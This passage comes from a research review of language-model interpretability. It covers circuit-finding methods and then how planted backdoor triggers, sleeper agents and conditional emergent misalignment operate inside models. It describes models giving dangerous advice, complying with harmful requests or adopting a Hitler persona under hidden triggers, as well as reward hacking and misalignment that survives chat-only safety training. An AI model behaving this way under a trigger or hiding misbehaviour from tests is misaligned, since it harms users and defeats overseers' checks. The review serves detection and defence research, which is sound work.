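In layer 7 of the addition model, when the required accuracy was 90% or more, combining two candidates, such as *x* + *y* and *y* alone, explained more inputs than either did separately. At 80%, single candidates explained as many inputs as the combinations.

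The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), with 64 possible inputs. A model could evaluate the parentheses first and then apply the outer NOT, or it could rewrite the expression as X OR NOT Y and evaluate that. In layer 10, when the required accuracy was 100%, one combination of steps explained 75% of inputs, while each of its members alone explained at most 50%. Another combination explained 88%, while each of its members alone explained less than 50%. When the required accuracy was 80%, every candidate could again cover all the inputs.

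A combined model cannot explain fewer inputs than its best member, because the procedure starts with that member's group, so only the size of the gain is informative. The procedure also forms the groups from the same swaps it uses to measure faithfulness, which may make the results look better than they would on new inputs.

The groups may not correspond to different algorithms either. The model may use the same method for two inputs but, by layer 7, have added *x* and *y* for only one of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore describe the network as being in different "computational states".

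In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added a test on new inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a location in layer 7 that seemed to store the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which activation swaps worked, one group consisted mostly of inputs where A and B were not both true. In those cases the answer equals C, so a location that tracks only C would appear to store the whole answer.

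They then trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belonged to. The classifiers worked with either the truth values of A, B and C or the model's internal features as input, so the boundary between the groups was not an accident of the original sample. The results also suggested that the hypothesis was missing a step, "A and B". After adding that step and repeating the analysis, they eventually recovered the full structure of the formula.

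### Grouping inputs before finding circuits

These methods need candidate algorithms, but Rai and colleagues looked for groups of inputs without specifying any. For each example, they scored every connection with a version of edge attribution patching and kept the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the total score. They compressed each resulting list to 20 numbers, used a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar lists, and then found one circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

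The method was applied to the same three models and four tasks, which were choosing the right name, finding objects in boxes, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed name prompts and sequences, it produced seven clusters, four with only name prompts and three with only sequences. Two of the name clusters corresponded to the number of people in the sentence. Circuits from the name clusters worked on name prompts and had almost no effect on sequences, and the reverse was true for circuits from the sequence clusters. Circuits from random groups of examples worked on both.

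The seven clusters are not evidence of seven mechanisms. Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis, and some of the name clusters had circuits that did not match any particular variant. The main gain over a single task-level circuit is that each cluster's circuit works on some examples and fails on others, which gives researchers a difference to investigate. Any improvement in score matters less, since the merged circuits already scored well.

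Within a single task, the method worked best where the evidence for different mechanisms was already strongest. For the seven pairs in which each variant's circuit failed on the other variant, it put 87–100% of examples in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The cluster circuits also divided the variants between them clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth. Random groups showed such a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

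The results depend on choices such as the number of clusters and the scoring method. For the within-task datasets, the automatic rule created too many clusters, so the researchers set the number to match the known variants. Someone studying a new model would not have that information. The method also relies on attribution scores that reflect what the model does. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring the same parts on the same examples and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the choice of scoring method could change the clusters.

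### Does a task have a stable circuit?

Li and Subramani also measured how much circuits agree between examples of a task. For each of 1,000 examples, they built a circuit from the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% with one scoring method and 78.4% with the other, compared with about 4% when the parts were individual neurons.

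Examples can have very similar circuits even if the model solves them in different ways, because the coarser circuits for unrelated tasks are similar too. Because of this overlap, ablating one task's coarse circuit also substantially harms the other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, including 14 whole MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating only the parts that addition did not share with another task removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

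At the neuron level, ablation is much more selective, but the circuits vary so much that they barely describe the task. Some of this variation may occur within a single mechanism. For example, the last-digit pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses different lookup features for 6 + 9 and 9 + 9, so its circuit would differ between the two sums even though the model solves them the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features instead of neurons were about as selective and only slightly more consistent.

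### Backup parts

An ablation can mislead even when it removes the right parts, because the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the task with Mary and John, identified "backup" heads in GPT-2 small. These heads normally do little, but they supply the right name when a researcher removes the heads that usually do so. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall.

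Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a network compensates on ordinary text when an attention head is removed. They compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the effect of removing the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They found such compensation for many later heads, in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

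Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases everything else by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or about 14.8, so it falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation.

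The removal test can therefore miss a mechanism that controls the answer in normal use. Comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it shows where this may be happening, and removing the head together with its suspected backups helps confirm it. The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting its output to zero triggered the rescaling effect on every token tested, while replacing its output with one from unrelated text did so on about 91%.

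### Several circuits that fit equally well

A circuit that passes every test may be only one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to check every subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also used interchange interventions to test two different algorithms, and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

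Networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, so large models may allow fewer than this one. But they can still allow more than one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose the right name on their own, and penalized each search for reusing connections found by an earlier one. Two of the circuits were 100% accurate but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 of these appeared in every circuit.

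They also found a circuit with only three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. McDougall and colleagues found that this head suppresses copying. Nothing in the circuit could direct the head's attention, so it probably attends to all words equally and lowers each name's score once per mention. John appears twice and Mary once, which would make "Mary" the more likely answer. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, and its accuracy is little evidence that the full model does the same.

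Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits they found are all active in normal operation. Their ablations are consistent with some redundancy, since removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. But they searched for sets of connections that could do the task in isolation, and a network with more than 30,000 connections may contain many such sets that it doesn't rely on.

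Stricter requirements narrow the range of circuits that qualify. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to select the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair shared 6% of their connections under the looser requirement and 34% under the stricter one.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few attention heads can carry the answer on the same task when a researcher swaps their outputs between prompts. Of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values, each had exactly one pair of heads that was enough. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy did not indicate how many heads a model needed.

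### Candidates that nobody wrote down

A test of causal abstraction can reject an algorithm that a researcher proposed, but it can't identify one that nobody thought of. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose the candidates. This can mislead researchers. In the research on GPT-2 and the iPhone prompt, for example, the original candidates were recalling "Apple" and copying "Google", and only later work showed that the model could also copy the answer from a product's name.

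For some tasks, people may not know any plausible algorithm. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give protein folding as an example and propose learning the algorithm's variables from the network's activity. They assume that many neurons receive the same inputs and affect the same outputs, so a few hidden factors can summarize them. They prove that such factors form a valid causal abstraction and show when the data determine them uniquely. So far they have tested the method only in simulations and on a network that does arithmetic, so it is not yet a practical alternative for language models.

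### A procedure for a new model

These results suggest the following procedure, using recall and copying as the example.

1. **Write down the candidates.** Include simple shortcuts, such as copying from the subject's name, and allow for inputs that none of the candidates explain.
2. **Build conflict inputs.** Each candidate should predict a different answer. Check that the model can use each mechanism, for example that it knows the fact when the prompt contains no false statement. Vary the wording, and set aside a portion of the inputs, including some whole formats, for the final test.
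3. **Score parts on each input separately.** Group the inputs by the parts they use and by the model's answers. Repeat this with a second scoring method and compare the groups with random ones.
4. **Patch within and between groups.** Choose pairs of inputs for which the candidates predict different results. Report the IIA together with the share of inputs explained.
5. **Look for backups and alternatives.** Compare each part's direct contribution with the effect of removing it, then remove suspected backups as well. Search again for a circuit that avoids the parts already found. If one exists, the first circuit may be sufficient without being the one the model uses.
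6. **Predict the held-out results before running them.** For each new input, state which mechanism should control the answer and what the model should say after each intervention. Include ordinary inputs on which the candidates agree, because the conflict itself may have changed which mechanism was stronger.

The final test needs enough interventions to support its conclusion. He and colleagues show that halving the distance between a circuit's success rate and the required threshold roughly quadruples the number needed. Before testing, they registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89% of the tests fell within the predicted range.

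## Does a hidden trigger build a new circuit or take over an existing one?

When a model can either recall a fact or copy from its prompt, researchers have to work out what determines which it does. A backdoor is easier to study because somebody planted the trigger and knows which behavior it switches on. Ordinary training can also create triggers by accident, but then nobody knows in advance what to look for.

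Training a network to respond to a planted trigger might add a separate circuit that carries out the whole behavior, or it might add only a way to recognize the trigger and activate parts that the model already uses for something else. Developers could delete a separate circuit safely, but deleting shared parts could damage ordinary abilities, much as removing BERT's shortcut heads damaged its better method.

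Backdoors became a prominent concern in AI safety in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, such a model behaves normally when the year in the prompt is 2023 but follows a hidden, dangerous policy when it is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the triggered behavior. This result was about the models' behavior, and later work has begun to trace how triggers act inside a network.

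### A harmless trigger

Much of this work uses the models described in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models with two harmless triggers planted in their pretraining text. Each trigger is three Latin words. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue English text in French, and after the other trigger they continue it in German.

These models suit the question because they also write French without the trigger whenever the preceding text is French. Researchers can therefore compare how the trigger and French text each lead the same model to write French. The output language is also easy to measure, and the experiment doesn't require training a model to do harm.

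*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for attention heads in models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an English passage followed by either a real trigger or a fake one. The fake triggers were Latin phrases that matched the real trigger's token count word by word, so the model had to process odd Latin in both cases.

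To find the "trigger heads", the researchers ran the model with a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They measured how much this raised the log-probability of the first word-piece of a French or German continuation. To find the "language heads", they ran the model on an English passage and replaced one head's output with its average output on passages in the target language, using no triggers in either.

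They compared the top ten heads from each test using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

| Heads on both lists | Different heads in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.43 |
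| 10 | 10 | 1 |

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists of ten heads had three to six in common. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average and have an expected index below 0.01.

Many of the same language heads also appeared in the tests for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads were not a side effect of planting the triggers. In each model, the head with the strongest overlap also produced similar output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

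### Why French and German differ

Lasnier and colleagues then compared how well the models predicted the continuation after removing the shared heads and after removing random heads. For German, removing the shared heads made predictions worse both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models.

The researchers suggest that French has redundant pathways because the models saw so much of it in training, whereas German made up less than 1% of the data. If so, backup parts would again be hiding the effect of an ablation. But the same result would occur if the shared heads normally contributed little to French. The patching experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows that a head's output can push the model toward French, not that the model needs that head.

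The overlap is also partial. Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads, and the comparison left out the MLPs. The test may also be biased toward shared heads, because it ranks heads by how much each one alone raises the probability of French. If many heads each did a small part of recognizing the trigger, none would rank highly.

### From the Latin words to French

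Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found just such a division of labor. They traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. Their main measure was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, which they call *LD*. They corrupted the trigger by replacing its nine tokens with noise, then restored one part of the network at a time and calculated

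$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted trigger. A part with a recovery of 62% would therefore raise LD from −0.9 to about 3.1.

In the first of the circuit's three phases, in roughly layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the position of its last token. This layer range agrees with the layer-by-layer patching by Lasnier and colleagues, in which the trigger's representation formed within the first 7.5–25% of the layers. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%.

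The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. Completely reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts.

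In the second phase, the signal passes through the middle layers without any MLP strengthening it. A probe trained to distinguish French from English text classified the triggered text as English through much of this phase, although it classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. Corrupting the last trigger position at any of these layers still prevented the switch to French, so the signal was present there even when the probe did not detect it.

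In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher logits for French words. It alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 recovered another 22%, but their effect varied widely between prompts and the researchers could not explain their role. One head in that layer was also among those that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both the French and the German trigger. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor, also found that MLPs mattered most.

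Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle phase as a detour at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. The evidence for that geometry is weak. Past about layer 5, the direction from English to French varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. The probe result is sounder, but it shows only that a classifier trained on 30 sentence pairs doesn't classify this signal as ordinary French text.

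### A bottleneck, but not a clean switch

The whole effect depended on the last trigger position. With common English words in place of noise, corrupting that position at a single layer removed about 95% of the push toward French. In the last few layers, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect.

Part of this result follows from the design of a transformer. The trigger came at the end of the prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the last position, so any influence on that token has to reach that position by the final layer. The result for earlier layers is more informative, because later heads could in principle have retrieved the information from the Latin words again after an early corruption, but did not.

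The signal at this position meets two of the requirements for a selector, because it appears long before the French logits rise and removing it changes the output language. But removing a selector should also leave the mechanisms it selects between intact, and corrupting the whole position sometimes made the model produce nonsense. The position also carries everything else the model needs to continue the text, so corrupting all of it is too broad to isolate the selector.

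Noise caused additional damage. In 6 of the 10 cases the researchers read, the model responded to noise with repeated characters, fragments of code or similar text rather than English. When they repeated the main measurements with common English words as the corruption, the results for later layers hardly changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The exact layer at which the signal forms is therefore less certain than the overall sequence.

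### Detecting the trigger is not the same as controlling the behavior

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search from whole positions to individual features. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into features like those used to study addition in Claude. They looked for features that were active at the end of a real trigger but not in ordinary text or in requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help exclude features that respond only to a change of language.

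They scored each feature by *F1*, which combines two rates. *Recall* is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and *precision* is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else. To test whether a feature controls the language switch, the researchers steered with it on 100 English prompts without the trigger and counted how many the model continued in the target language. They also ablated the top-scoring features on triggered prompts and measured how far the rate of switching fell. The table shows their best results in layer 15 of the 8B model.

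| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Switched when steered | Fall in switching when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

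All six groups contain a perfect detector, but only features from the residual stream gave much control. The entries in a row can come from different autoencoders, so they don't all describe one feature. In a single autoencoder for the French trigger, though, the best detector had an F1 of 0.999. Steering with one of that autoencoder's features produced French on 89% of prompts, and ablation lowered the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%.

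The three-phase circuit suggests a reason. By layer 15, the trigger signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. A feature in that layer's attention or MLP output can respond to the signal perfectly, but removing that response leaves the signal in the residual stream.

High scores can also mislead near the end of the network. In the residual stream after layer 31, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, for an F1 of 0.32. A gradient-based attribution method, similar to those used to find circuits, ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. But steering with this feature or the other two candidates in that layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three changed the rate of triggered French from 71% to 77%. These features apparently reflect that the model is about to write French.

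For German, ablating the features could stop the switch, but steering with them could not cause it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the full explanation, because they also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, and steering with a feature from one of these switched 93% of English prompts to German. The model can therefore be steered into German, but not with the features that best identified the trigger. The researchers couldn't check whether the trigger normally uses this feature, because inserting that autoencoder alone stopped the German trigger from working.

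The same distinction applies to sleeper agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that simple probes could detect their triggered state, even when the probes' training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Such probes could be useful for monitoring, but they don't identify what a developer would have to change.

### Do harmful backdoors work the same way?

Every Gaperon model can write French, and nothing in its training discourages it. A backdoor that makes a model give dangerous instructions usually also has to overcome safety training, and might need its own components to do that. Lasnier and colleagues leave this question open. Other experiments from 2026 address it, mostly with backdoors added during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

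In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied several backdoors in Qwen3-8B. They ran the clean and backdoored versions of the model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most. Five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors, and they then tested them on the other backdoors too. The table gives the best result from any single feature.

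| Triggered behavior | Reduction when suppressed | Rate without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98% | 72% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by direct weight editing | 42% | 30% |

As in the Gaperon models, the features that stopped a behavior when suppressed were often not the ones that caused it when amplified. The feature whose suppression most reduced the unsafe advice never produced such advice when amplified. Another feature produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts when amplified, but suppressing it reduced the advice by only 14%.

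These results favor the view that harmful backdoors reuse existing parts, since the autoencoders were made for the ordinary models, not the backdoored ones. But such an autoencoder can describe a backdoored model only with the features it already has, so it could miss something new. *Concept Influence* (2026) used a method that can find features that changed during sleeper-agent training. Those features were good at identifying the training examples responsible, though this again is evidence of detection rather than control.

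In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared triggers that all made models comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's internal activity. From the middle layers onward, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two unusual words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style. The changes varied more in the early layers. This resembles the Gaperon circuit, in which the model first recognizes the Latin words and later produces French. However, the triggers led to similar answers, which may make the activity similar even if different circuits produce it.

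*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a backdoor uses separate parts of the network. Removing 0.13% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from 90.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 70.9% on math problems and from 69.4% to 67.9% on a broad knowledge test. The search penalized any overlap between the backdoor's parts and the rest of the network, so it would tend to find a separable set if one existed, but a less restricted search might not find the same set.

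A backdoor that can be disabled by removing a small set of neurons could still reuse an existing circuit. Removing the neurons that recognize the trigger would disable the backdoor even if ordinary parts of the model produced the harmful answer. They also found that, for a backdoor that caused refusals, about 1.7% of the neurons could produce the triggered behavior alone. They describe this circuit as separate from normal abilities, but by their own figures nearly all of those neurons also belong to the network that remains after the backdoor is removed, which points toward reuse.

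How a model acquired a backdoor may affect how concentrated it is in a few attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating a single attention head in a critical layer lowered the success of several triggers by 38–60%, whereas no early head in the Gaperon circuit accounted for more than about 3%. The experiments used different backdoors and interventions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

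None of these studies of harmful triggers repeats the comparison that Lasnier and colleagues made for French. Researchers would need to find the heads through which a trigger produces harmful instructions, then compare them with the heads the same model uses to produce similar instructions without the trigger, for example after a user's prompts have overcome its refusals. A large overlap would suggest that the backdoor mostly adds a new way to activate an ability the model already had.

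## Can ordinary training produce misbehavior that appears only in some contexts?

A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody planted. Researchers noticed this while studying *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on many unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

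In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterward, and adding a prompt during training that explains the bad behavior. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the training data, a pattern the researchers call *conditional misalignment*. It resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger is a side effect of the data. The trigger is narrow, but once it is present, the model misbehaves on many subjects, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

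### Fish recipes and Python strings

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed one, and had another model judge the answers.

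GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner. These rates are for three selected questions and are not averages. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

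In the second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so the harmful and harmless data looked nothing alike. They tested the models without a *system prompt* (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) and with a harmless one that asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
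|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in even 10% harmless conversation made GPT-4o look almost normal without the cue. The mixture may teach the model to tell the contexts apart, since code-like prompts came with bad answers and conversational ones with good answers. A larger share of insecure code raised the average rate of misbehavior under the coding prompt, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

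The third experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, had the weakest effect. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about 10 out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). That was about ten times the rate without the prompt. The later training had removed most of the conditional misbehavior too, although one of the models still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions.

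Changing the stated reason for the insecure code also left a trigger in one model. In the 2025 study, models didn't become broadly misaligned if the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they added similar text about preparing class materials to the questions. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same added text.

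### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behavior or makes it seem reasonable. For example, a developer who has to train on insecure code might put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. Because the instruction already accounts for the insecure code, training changes the model's general behavior less. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

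Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with this instruction. The instruction brought the misalignment back, which is unsurprising because it calls for malice. But "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers, though not in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

Prompts with the opposite meaning can work too. One dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. The 90 questions all request an unusual answer format. A model trained on this data said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Seven of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt.

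Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate to nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation. The prompts "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the behavior back, though the second prompt's effect ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs. Every training example carried the same instruction, so nothing in the data separated its meaning from its wording. A mechanism that responds to words like "unexpected" and "character" would reduce the training error just as well as one that responds to the full instruction.

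This doesn't happen with every inoculation prompt. Another one asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, and only very similar prompts brought the Hitler persona back.

### Do a model's own answers and reasoning help?

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. That training differs from the experiments above in at least two ways: the model probably learns from answers it wrote itself (*on-policy* training), and it writes out its reasoning before answering.

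Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate both conditions with trivia questions and obviously false answers. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions when the exact inoculation prompt was present.

| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
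|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with reasoning that the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

On-policy training also eliminated misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 under two variants of the prompt, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning. In a similar experiment, it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers was lowest when the researchers kept the reasoning in the training data. But the rate still fell by 12 of the 15 percentage points when they deleted the reasoning before training, so something else about those answers, perhaps their format, must account for most of the improvement.

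These results make Anthropic's success with inoculation more plausible, but they don't show that its models have no such trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training prompt, so the 75–90% reduction doesn't measure how the models behave with it.

### General and conditional tendencies

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training produces both general and conditional misalignment because a model can reduce its error on bad examples in two ways. It can shift its behavior everywhere, or it can learn a tendency tied to features of those examples, such as code templates. Training does some of each. Harmless data or an inoculation prompt mostly counteracts the general shift, but the conditional tendency remains.

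A sum can produce the same pattern, so this account doesn't require a gate. In an invented example, the good answer's logit starts 5 above the bad answer's. Training on insecure code reduces this lead by 2 on every prompt and by another 3 on prompts that look like code. Training on harmless conversations then undoes only the general reduction.

| Invented example | Lead without a code cue | Chance of the bad answer | Lead with a code cue | Chance of the bad answer |
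|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.7% |
| After insecure code | 3 | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| After harmless conversations | 5 | 0.7% | 2 | 12% |

The example also fits the finding that the remedies usually lower the rate of misbehavior under the trigger, although the Hitler persona's near-100% rate is an exception.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar pattern, which they called context-dependent misalignment, in a more realistic setting. Their models had learned *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a task, and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Here the safety training seems to have created the divide, because it covered only chat-like prompts.

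### Persona directions

Insecure code contains no medical advice or opinions about Hitler, so fine-tuning on it probably activates something the model had already learned. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the leading explanation, which involves *persona directions*, directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. To find one, researchers average the residual-stream activations under prompts that tell the model to show a trait, then subtract the average under prompts that tell it to suppress the trait. Hong and colleagues also subtracted averages to find the direction for reasoning and recall.

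Wang et al. (2025) and Chen et al. (2025) showed that steering along such directions can cause or suppress misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin call these directions "gateway features" because one direction seems to give access to many ways of responding that the model already contains. Steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This fits the idea that the direction selects which computations later layers perform, but any signal that later layers must process would show the same pattern.

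In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The models behaved maliciously only when the trigger was present. In the Qwen model, activity along the "evil" persona direction stayed near its normal level without the trigger and rose sharply with it.

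That is a correlation, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, and it is weaker evidence for a selector because they averaged the activity over the model's response. A model already writing something malicious will probably show more activity along an "evil" direction, whatever caused it to start.

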